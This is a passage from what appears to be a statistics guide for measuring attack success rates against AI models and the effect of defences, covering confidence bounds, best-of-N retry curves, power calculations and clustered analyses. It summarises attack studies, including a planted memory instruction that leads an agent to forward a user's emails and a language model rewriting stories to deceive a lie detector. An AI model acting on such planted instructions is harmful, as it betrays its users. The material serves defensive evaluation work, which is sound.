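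A test that separates vulnerable models from robust ones well can replace a large number of prompts. Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of robust ones. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of vulnerable to robust is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 0.1%. If a campaign instead succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 85% of robust ones, even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. These percentages are invented, and measuring real ones would require running the same campaign against models already known to be vulnerable or robust. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

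### What the bounds take for granted

Like the confidence intervals, these formulas assume independent trials, and prompts written from one template are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose 520 prompts came from 52 templates and all ten prompts from each template always had the same outcome. The test would then amount to 52 trials. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%, and a model with a true rate of 1% would pass 59% of the time instead of 0.5%. Real prompts are less alike than that, so the true figures lie in between.

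The likelihood ratio and the false-certification probability also require an assumed success rate, and the whole table depends on it. Kaur takes the rates from published estimates, which are sparse, and applies the same ones to every benchmark. A laboratory that does not know whether a failure occurs once in a hundred attempts or once in ten thousand cannot tell which column of the claims table applies. The upper bound is safer to publish because it does not require an assumed rate.

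A clean result also means only that the judge detected no success. The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of real successes in Wan and colleagues' work. If a judge misses that many, zero detected successes in 520 trials puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of detected successes and about 1.0% on the true rate. A judge that misses fewer successes lowers the bound on the true rate without more trials.

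The hardest assumption to check is that the test prompts represent real attacks. A test with no successful attack puts an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks like those tested, and no calculation can extend that limit to different ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

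Results for one model can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. By the rule of three, this implies an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate, but only for that environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%, but Willison notes that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

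### Why a low rate may not stop an attacker who retries

An attacker often needs only one success. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is the rate at which all n attempts in a test would fail with probability 5%. After a test with no successful attack, an attacker who also makes n attempts could therefore still succeed with a probability of up to 95%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance over N attempts is at most 10%, researchers need about 28 × N trials without a successful attack, or more than 28,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

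Nguyen and colleagues observed such an effect without any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model, in their original wording. With one response per request, their model judge found no success. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half the requests. The two results are compatible. Finding 0 successes in 50 responses only limits the success rate to at most 5.8%, and a rate of 0.7% per response is enough for a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 responses.

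A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.7% would also have produced a 50% success rate, even if the model had never complied, because one positive verdict among a hundred responses counted as a success. Errors that hardly matter for one response accumulate, so validating the judge on single responses is not enough for a test that allows many attempts. The check for refusal phrases counted a success for all 50 requests.

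### How differences between prompts change the curve

The formula for N attempts assumes that every attack case is equally easy. In the invented experiment, the attack succeeds in 20% of trials with the defence on. Many mixtures of easy and hard cases have this average, but retries help the attacker much more in some than in others. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.

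| Success rates of the 100 cases | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every case | 20% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| 40% for half, 0% for half | 20% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Spread smoothly from 0% to 100%, most of them low | 20% | 49% | 71% | 87% |
| 100% for 20 cases, 0% for 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For a given average, any variation between cases lowers the curve, because repeated attempts are wasted on cases where the attack has already succeeded or rarely succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average can also hide a change in this variation. When they made a model's output more random, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but the distribution of rates across prompts changed greatly.

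In published results for recent models, repeated attacks succeed much less often than a fixed success rate per attempt would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A fixed rate of 4.7% would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0% within 15 attempts. A fixed rate would have given 38%. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, whereas a fixed rate of 17.8% would reach that level after eight. The fixed-rate formula overstates the danger in these tests, but the rate for a single attempt understates it far more. Neither accounts for an attacker who learns from each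 failure and may therefore make better attempts later.

For an attack that must work every time, the question is instead how often all of several attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* estimates this by adapting the statistical model described below. In the table's mixtures, five successes in a row would occur in 0.03% of cases if every case had a success rate of 20%, and in 20% of cases if the attack always worked on 20 of them.

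### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testing every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so researchers want to predict the curve from fewer attempts. The naive method applies 1 − (1 − p)^N to each prompt's measured success rate p and averages the results. It treats a prompt with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, which is the mistake the rule of three is meant to prevent. A prompt with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no success in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

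*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SABER, a method that assumes the prompts' success rates follow a Beta distribution. The same type of distribution describes a single uncertain rate in a Bayesian interval. Two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. The smooth mixture in the table above has α = 0.5 and β = 2.

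The researchers first make n attempts on each prompt and count the successes. They then find the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, taking into account that each count is itself subject to chance. Under the fitted distribution, the success rate for a large number of attempts N is approximately:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The version that performed best in most tests starts from the success rate measured after n attempts and uses only α:

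ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

In the smooth mixture, 13% of cases are still unbroken after 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, which leaves about 4%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using each combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish how the true success rate changed with the number of attempts. They then sampled 100 of those attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the twelve results in its main table average 1.66. In one combination, the true rate was 92.6%, the naive method predicted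 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

A ranking of attacks or defences by single attempts may be wrong for an attacker who makes many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, one attack had a fitted success rate of about 27% for a single attempt and another had about 15%. The second attack overtook the first by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%.

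The Beta distribution is an approximation. It passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two, partly because unusually many requests had rates close to 0% or 100%. It also implies that the attack eventually succeeds on every prompt. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which the attack never succeeds on a share of prompts, so the curve levels off below 100%. SABER's remaining errors were at most 6 points and were mostly underestimates, which are more dangerous for a defender than overestimates.

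The experiment did not include highly resistant models, since the success rate after 1,000 attempts exceeded 72% in every combination. The good predictions may not carry over to a system on which almost all attempts fail. If no attempt succeeds, the fit sets every success rate to zero, because that makes the observed counts most probable. It then predicts no risk at any number of attempts, so researchers have to use the upper bound from the rule of three instead.

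## How many trials are needed to show that a defence works?

Detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 30% to 20% takes about 294 independent trials per arm with an ordinary two-sample test. If both arms use the same attack cases, 77 cases can be enough, but testing a defence that stops some attacks and lets new ones through may take more than 300. Studies of rare successes need many more trials, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes more than 4,600 per arm.

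### The sample-size formula

Planning starts with the smallest effect worth detecting. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, gives the example of a blood-pressure study. The researchers want to detect a drop of 15 millimetres of mercury with 80% power at a 5% significance level, and they know from similar experiments how much the readings vary. For success rates, the variation follows from the rates themselves, so researchers only have to choose the two rates, the power and the significance level. With p₁ and p₂ as the true rates and p̄ as their average, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power if:

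n per arm = (1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 1.96 limits false positives to 5%. The factor 0.842 sets the power at 80%, because 80% of a normal curve lies below the point 0.842 standard errors above its centre. The first square root describes the random variation if the defence does nothing, and the second describes it if the two rates really differ.

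For 30% and 20%, the average is 25%. The first term is 1.96 × 0.612 = 1.200 and the second is 0.842 × 0.608 = 0.512. The square of their sum is 2.93, and dividing by 0.1² gives 293.2, which rounds up to 294 trials. For 90% power, the factor 0.842 becomes 1.282 and the number of trials rises to 392.

The same formula also gives the power of an experiment whose size is already fixed:

z = (√n × (p₁ − p₂) − 1.96 × first root) / second root

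With 100 trials per arm, z is (1 − 1.200) / 0.608 = −0.33. About 37% of a normal curve lies below that point, so the power is about 37%.

| True success rates | Trials per arm for 80% power | Power with 100 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 1,251 | 12% |
| 30% and 20% | 294 | 37% |
| 30% and 15% | 121 | 72% |
| 30% and 10% | 62 | 95% |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 27% |

As with the margin of a confidence interval, halving the difference takes roughly four times as many trials.

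Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 100 trials per arm and rates around 25%, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be significant, so if the true drop is 10 points, every significant result overstates it. A team that uses such a result to choose the sample size for its next experiment will make that experiment too small as well.

The invented experiment has 500 trials per arm, but five runs of the same 100 cases are worth fewer than 500 independent trials.

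### Minimum detectable effects and Cohen's h

The budget or the benchmark often fixes the number of trials. Researchers can then calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that the experiment can detect with a given power. With 100 trials per arm, an attack success rate of 30% without the defence and 80% power, this effect is about 16 percentage points, so the defence would have to lower the rate to about 14% or lower. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of unsafe tool use by agents, reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points with about 252 trials per arm.

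The same number of points is easier to detect near 0% or 100% than in the middle of the scale, because extreme rates vary less. Cohen's h corrects for this by converting each rate to an angle, measured in radians, before subtracting:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

A drop from 60% to 50% has a Cohen's h of 0.20, one from 30% to 20% has 0.23, and one from 10% to 0% has 0.64. The number of trials per arm for 80% power is approximately 2 × (2.80 / h)², where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.842. For the drop from 30% to 20%, this gives 292 trials per arm, close to the 294 from the longer formula.

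The conventional labels for h (0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large) are a poor guide in security. Halving an attack success rate of 1% gives an h of only 0.06, but could prevent thousands of thefts in a system that handles millions of emails.

A power calculation can also go wrong by using the formula for a different design. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether agents that operate a user's applications disclose private information to the wrong people. They used 117 scenarios in the main study and 50 in a second study, where the agents worked through the screen. For a comparison of two rates, they report minimum detectable effects of 11.7 and 17.2 points at 80% power. The corresponding values of Cohen's h, 0.259 and 0.396, equal 2.80 / √n, which is the formula for comparing one measured rate with a known rate. With two separate arms of these sizes, the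 minimum detectable h values are 0.37 and 0.56. From a baseline leakage rate of 65%, which reproduces the paper's conversion of h into points, these correspond to rises of about 16 and 23 points.

The mistake does not undermine the main findings, since the best and worst agents differed by 84 points and the strongest defence reduced leakage by 25 points. It matters for a gap of 12 or 15 points, which the main study could detect reliably, judging by the paper's figures. A paired analysis might still detect such a gap, because all agents faced the same scenarios.

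### Fisher's exact test and rare successes

The formula relies on a normal curve, which fits poorly when one arm has only a few successes. Fisher's exact test does not use the normal curve. It takes the total number of successes in both arms as given and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as observed. For 30 successes against 20 in 100 trials each, it gives a p-value of 0.14, while the formula gives 0.10. Because Fisher's test is more conservative, it needs more trials, about 313 per arm instead of 294 for true rates of 30% and 20%.

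*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) applies this test to attacks on an agent's memory. A planted document tells the agent to forward outgoing emails to an outside address. The agent saves the instruction in one session and may act on it in a later one. Leong tested six defences on nine models, with 40 runs per condition, and reports a power of 0.21 for detecting a difference between 0% and 10%.

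If one arm of an experiment has no successes in 40 runs, the other needs at least six in 40 for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. Five successes give a p-value of 0.055, and six give 0.026. If the second arm's true success rate is 10%, it averages four successes and reaches six in only 21% of experiments. At a true rate of 20%, it reaches six in 84%.

Leong also estimates how many runs per arm would give 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points. The table compares these estimates with the formula's results, with and without a continuity correction. This correction brings the normal approximation closer to Fisher's test.

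| True success rates | Leong's estimate | Formula | Formula with continuity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 80 | 74 | 93 |
| 5% and 15% | 160 | 141 | 160 |
| 10% and 20% | 250 | 199 | 219 |
| 50% and 60% | 450 | 388 | 408 |

The last two estimates are higher than necessary, since 250 runs per arm would give about 85% power to detect a difference between 10% and 20%. For 0% against 10%, the correction is too large, so an exact calculation is better.

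Forty runs were enough to detect the effects Leong expected. Removing the tool with which the agent recalls stored facts cut the attack success rate from at least 97.5% to 0% in eight of the nine models, a drop that is obvious without careful statistics. Leong acknowledges that the design could easily have missed a defence that stops one attack in ten. The power figures also depend on the runs being independent, but Leong set the models to give nearly the same output every time.

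Showing that a defence works is harder with benchmarks of harmful requests, because well-defended models rarely comply. Kaur used 8,000 simulated experiments for each setting to calculate the power of eight test suites to detect a halving of a 1% compliance rate. Their power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
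| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures match a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. With a two-sided test, the power would be about 15% for AdvBench and 47% for SafetyBench. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per arm with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test. Half of the suites have enough prompts to detect a drop in the rate from 8% to 4%.

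The comparison treats the suites as interchangeable, but they measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites in support of similar claims about safety. The table therefore shows what a suite of a given size can detect at an assumed rate, but does not rank the suites by quality.

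### How many cases a paired design saves

When both arms use the same attack cases, McNemar's test compares them case by case and counts only the cases whose outcome changed. If the defence does nothing, each of these cases is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. For ten stopped attacks and no new successes, the p-value is therefore the probability of getting ten heads or ten tails in ten tosses, which is the 0.002 given earlier.

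The number of cases depends on how many change in each direction. Let u be the share of cases in which the defence stops an attack that worked without it, and v the share in which an attack newly succeeds. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level:

n cases = (1.96 × √(u + v) + 0.842 × √(u + v − (u − v)²))² / (u − v)²

In every row of the following table, the success rate falls from 30% to 20%.

| Attacks stopped | New successes | Cases needed |
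|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 0% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 24% | 14% | 296 |
| 25% | 15% | 312 |

In the third row, the arms' outcomes are unrelated, so pairing does not help and the result nearly equals the unpaired 294. In the first row, 100 paired cases would give 94% power, compared with 37% for two separate samples of 100.

New successes are hard to avoid entirely, because some outcomes change between runs even without a defence. Running the undefended system twice on a few dozen cases shows how often this happens and gives a rough value of v for planning.

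Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed when attacks rarely succeed. In the best case, where a defence halves a 1% attack success rate without letting any new attack through, an exact McNemar test needs about 1,600 prompts for 80% power. That is roughly a third of Kaur's 4,670, but still three times the size of AdvBench.

The pairs have to match in everything except the defence. *PACE* (2026), a study of access controls for agents that use tools, specifies an exact McNemar test on identical cases, with the same target version and text-generation settings. *Safety Game* (2025) combines McNemar's test with a power analysis to compare methods of choosing a model's answer on the 11,435 questions of the full SafetyBench. Those methods always give the same answer to the same question, so only more questions, not repeated runs, can increase the power.

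### Estimating power by simulation

Researchers can estimate power by simulating the experiment when trials share attack cases, cases share templates, and the analysis uses a model that accounts for both, because no simple formula covers that design. They assume an effect, generate many artificial datasets with the planned structure, run the planned analysis on each, and record whether it finds the effect. The estimated power is the share of datasets in which it does.

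Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, planned their study this way. People and a language model rewrote true and false stories to mislead an automatic lie detector, with up to ten attempts per story. The researchers wanted to know whether the gap between human and machine attackers depended on whether the original story was true. Several attackers worked on the same story, and several stories shared a topic, so the results were not independent.

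They first fitted a multilevel model to a pilot study of 386 attack sequences. The model separates the variation between topics, stories and individual attacks. They then treated its estimates as the true values and generated 1,000 artificial data sets for each candidate sample size. The planned test found the effect in 76% of the data sets with 304 sequences, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608. When they set the effect to zero to check the method, the test gave a false positive about 5% of the time.

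A pilot can overstate the effect, so the team repeated the simulations with smaller effects. At three quarters of the pilot effect, 608 sequences still gave 80% power, but at half the effect, 1,216 were needed. At a quarter, no sample size they tried reached 80% power. They chose a target of 650, allowing for the loss of about 10% of the data.

The actual loss was 24% of the 660 sequences. The researchers excluded 52 by the language model because a rewrite was too short, 37 by people who failed attention checks, and another 70 by people whose rewrites strayed too far from the original story. These exclusions removed 32% of the human sequences and 16% of the machine ones, leaving 501 in total.

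In security experiments, researchers may have to exclude trials because a connection failed, a tool crashed or a judge's verdict was unreadable. To allow for this, they divide the number of usable trials they need by the share they expect to keep. If the invented experiment needed 294 usable trials per arm and lost 24%, it would have to start with 387 per arm.

Pfründer and colleagues also planned for a 5% significance level but reported results at a stricter 1%. In a comparison of two rates, that change raises the required number of trials by about half, and correcting for many comparisons has a similar effect. The stricter level did no harm here because the difference between the language model and people was so large. The model made 90.6% of lies pass as truth, compared with 52.7% for people, and made 4.2% of truths look like lies, compared with 52.2% for people.

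### Why power should not come from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate their experiment's power from the difference they measured, to learn whether the defence does nothing or the sample was too small. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this observed power cannot answer the question, because the p-value alone determines it. For a standard test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower observed power.

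In the invented experiment, if the researchers calculate the power of 37% before the first run, they learn that 100 trials per arm will probably miss a drop from 30% to 20%, and they can still plan a larger experiment. If they run only 100 trials per arm, measure exactly 30% and 20%, and then calculate the power for those rates, they get 37% again, which adds nothing to the p-value of 0.10.

Among non-significant results, those with the highest observed power have the lowest p-values, so they are the strongest evidence that an effect exists. Some researchers argue the opposite, that if a test had high observed power and its result was not significant, there is probably no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the power approach paradox.

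The true effect can also be larger than the minimum detectable effect, even when the result is not significant. With 100 trials per arm, the invented experiment has about 97% power to detect a fall from 30% to 9%, a drop of 21 points. Its result was not significant, but the 95% interval for the measured drop extends to 21.9 points, so the data are still compatible with a drop that large.

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) gives a medical example using hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups and equal 1 if there is no difference. A ratio of 0.86 with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91 and a ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01 both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. Only the intervals show that the first result is almost uninformative about the treatment,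 while the second rules out any effect that would matter to a patient.

Goel and Gurevych report observed power of at least 99.7% for each of four comparisons. In one, an agent's leakage rose from 14% to 43% when it had to work through the screen. The 99.7% power for this comparison is based on a sample of 50, but the 43% is based on the 14 runs in which the agent engaged with the task. Its Wilson interval runs from 21% to 67%, and the power figure does not reflect that uncertainty.

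*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists observed power among the common reporting errors. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics condemn power calculations made after an experiment too broadly and treat those made beforehand too kindly. The objection is fair, since a planned calculation can also use a badly chosen effect size. Observed power is useless because its effect size comes from the results, not because of when it is calculated. Leong's power of 0.21 for comparing 0% with 10% describes the design correctly even if calculated afterwards, because that difference does not come from the results.

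### Showing that two rates are practically equal

A non-significant difference may mean that two systems perform alike, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference between them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending computers. In each of 23 contests, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and one protecting its own, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

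The attackers gained access in 13 of 46 attempts (28.3%), and the defenders fixed at least one weakness in 25 of 46 (54.3%), a significant difference. The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter definitions of success. They fixed a weakness without interrupting the service in 11 cases (23.9%), and did so while also keeping the attacker out in 7 (15.2%). Neither result differs significantly from the attackers' 13. Balassone and colleagues describe this as "comparable performance" and "near-parity".

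The data do not support that reading. For 13 against 11, the 95% interval runs from a 13.6-point advantage for the defenders to a 22.3-point advantage for the attackers. With 46 attempts per side and an attack rate of 28%, the study had 80% power only if the true defence rate was below about 7% or above about 57%. For 13 against 7, the attackers succeeded almost twice as often as the defenders, and the interval extends to an attacker advantage of 29.7 points. The results neither establish an attacker advantage nor rule one out.

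The study also used Fisher's test on paired data, on the grounds that ignoring the pairs makes significance harder to reach. That is true when the paired outcomes tend to agree. Under the strictest definition, an attack on a machine and the defence of that machine cannot both succeed, because a defence counts only if the attacker stays out. When we pair them, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.26 and Fisher's test gives 0.21, so the unpaired test was less cautious.

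To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. Instead of assuming no difference, as in the usual test, they assume that the difference is at least as large as the margin and check whether the data refute this. To do so, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. Hoenig and Heisey, citing 1987 work by Donald Schuirmann, explain that the rates are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

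For 13 against 11, the 90% interval runs from about −11 to 19 points. Balassone and colleagues could therefore claim equivalence only if they considered a difference of 20 points unimportant. If both true rates are p and the margin is Δ, the number of trials per arm for 80% power is:

n per arm = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / Δ²

At a common rate of 26%, the formula gives 330 attempts per side for a margin of 10 percentage points and 1,319 for a margin of 5. It assumes the true rates are exactly equal, and even a small real difference raises the number of attempts needed.

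Security teams often need only one side of this test. To replace an expensive filter with a cheaper one, they have to show that the cheaper filter is not much worse, but they don't need to rule out that it is better. A non-inferiority test does this with a single margin. If the team accepts an increase of up to 5 points in the attack success rate, the upper end of the interval for the increase must be below 5 points.

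Schmidt and colleagues describe what can happen without such a margin. In one group of patients in a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the hazard ratio for severe bleeding was 0.86, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.87. The investigators concluded that there was no increase in bleeding, although the interval included an increase of 87%. The result would have failed the test with Schmidt and colleagues' illustrative margin of 1.25.

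A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. Whether the rates count as equivalent then depends on the choice of margin, which Schmidt and colleagues call a possible source of contention. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, because almost any two rates are equivalent if it is wide enough. Researchers without a preset margin can report differences as non-significant without claiming that the rates are equal, as Goel and Gurevych did for their smaller experiments on two or three agents.

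## When do repeated runs count as new evidence?

Running the same attack cases again produces new evidence about how often those cases succeed, but much less about attacks in general, because an attack that worked in the first run will probably work in the next. Researchers who count every repeat as a separate trial can make the evidence for a defence look far stronger than it is.

In the invented experiment, five runs per arm give 150 successes in 500 trials without the defence and 100 in 500 with it. The standard test for two separate samples, which treats all these trials as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.0003, compared with 0.10 for a single run per arm. An inconclusive result now looks almost certain, even though the rates are unchanged and the extra trials all come from the same 100 cases. Published studies also treat repeated trials as independent, and *Mind the GAP* acknowledges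 that its test ignores the correlation between trials.

### How much a repeated run is worth

The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of two runs of the same case are. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 every run of a case has the same outcome. Suppose ρ is 0.6 in the undefended arm, where the success rate is 30%. An attack that worked in one run then has a 72% chance of working in another, and an attack that failed has a 12% chance.

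The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of the measured rate. With m trials per case:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With five runs and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 trials are as informative as about 147 independent ones. The table uses the formula for both arms, and its p-values are calculated as if the arms were unrelated groups.

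| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials per arm | p-value for 30% against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 278 | 0.0065 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 147 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | 0.10 |

Further runs soon add little. At ρ = 0.6, ten runs of the 100 cases are equivalent to 156 independent trials, and fifty runs to 164. The limit, however many runs are made, is 100 / 0.6, or about 167. Running 500 different cases once each would be equivalent to 500 independent trials, provided the cases were not variants of one another.

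The formula also applies to prompts written from one template. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 again give a design effect of 3.4. Weak correlation in a large group can therefore reduce the effective number of trials by the same factor as strong correlation in a small group. Kaur advises against using the effective number of trials in a Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends methods that model the correlation directly.

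Researchers can estimate ρ from their own data if they have at least two runs per case. Suppose the 150 successes in the undefended arm are distributed like this:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 51 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 15 |

The variance between runs of the same case averages 0.084. The variance of the 100 case averages is 0.144, but 0.084 / 5, or 0.017, of that is noise from the runs. The remaining 0.127 reflects real differences between the cases. The correlation is the share of the total variance due to these differences, 0.127 / (0.127 + 0.084), or 0.60.

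In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller also warns against making the output less random to get steadier results. In the same true-or-false example, a model that always gives its more probable answer gets each question either always right or always wrong. The score from a single run is exactly as uncertain as before, but repeats no longer reduce the uncertainty, because ρ has risen to 1.

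### Averaging, clustered standard errors and resampling

The simplest remedy is to average the runs within each case before the analysis. A case with four successes in five runs gets a score of 0.8, and the analysis then has 100 observations instead of 500. In the example above, the 100 scores have a standard deviation of 0.38, so the standard error is 0.38 / √100, or 3.8 percentage points. Pooling all 500 trials would give a standard error of 2.0 points.

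Miller recommends this for repeated answers. For questions that come in related groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. With s for the score of a trial, s̄ for the overall mean and n for the number of trials:

clustered standard error = √(pooled standard error² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum includes every pair of different trials in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If trials in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, most products are positive and the standard error grows. When every case has the same number of runs, the result is practically the same as averaging first, but this formula also works for clusters of different sizes.

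The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

When two arms share their cases, researchers calculate the difference between the arms' averages for each case, then the standard error of the mean difference. In the invented experiment, if ρ is 0.6 in both arms and the case averages of the two arms are uncorrelated, the standard error is 5.0 points and the interval for the drop barely excludes zero. If the correlation between the case averages is 0.7 instead, the standard error falls to 2.8 points, the interval runs from 4.5 to 15.5 points and the p-value is about 0.0003.

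This p-value matches the one from the pooled analysis only by coincidence. Pooling exaggerates the evidence by ignoring the resemblance between runs, and understates it by ignoring the shared cases. The two errors can cancel out, but checking whether they do requires the results for each case.

Matching run 1 of one arm with run 1 of the other, and so on, does not make repeated runs of the same attack independent. Suppose each attack is run five times in each arm, and a defence completely stops ten attacks that used to work every time but changes no other results. Counting each attack once gives ten changes in one direction and a p-value of 0.002 on McNemar's test. Counting every run separately gives 50 changes and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

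Another remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole cases instead of single trials, so all ten trials of a case stay together. If several cases share a template, the researchers resample whole templates.

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Detection*, which tests whether language models protect users from rental scams. They wrote 20 fictional housing scenarios, each with 12 scam versions and 3 versions that were not scams, and resampled the 20 scenarios with replacement 10,000 times. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, intervened in 58 of the 240 scam cases, or 24.2%. The resampled interval runs from 13.3% to 37.1%, while a Wilson interval that treats the 240 cases as independent would run from 19.2% to 30.0%.

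GPT-4.1-mini intervened in half the scam cases. Resampling gave an interval of 44.6% to 55.4%, slightly narrower than the 43.7% to 56.3% the Wilson formula would give. Every scenario contains the same mix of scam types, so if a model's reaction depends mainly on the type of scam, the scenarios resemble one another more closely than random groups of 12 cases would. Grouping then makes the estimate more precise.

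The cluster bootstrap works poorly with few clusters. For roughly normal data, its interval is about a fifth narrower than a standard small-sample interval with nine clusters, and almost a tenth narrower with 20. Some alternatives have had little testing. For example, Arawjo built intervals for repeated runs into a statistics toolkit but has not yet published a validation of them.

### Hierarchical models

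A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, explicitly describes the differences between cases. The most common version for success counts treats the log-odds of a successful attack (the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate) as the sum of an overall level, an effect of the defence and an effect of the individual case. The case effects follow a normal curve, and the model estimates the curve's width from the data.

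Each case's estimate then also uses the results from the other cases, which statisticians call partial pooling. A simpler model, in which the case rates follow a Beta distribution, makes the effect easy to calculate. With an average rate of 30% and ρ = 0.6, an attack that succeeded in all five runs gets an estimated rate of 92% instead of 100%, and one that failed in all five gets 3.5% instead of 0%. After a single successful run, the estimate would be 72%.

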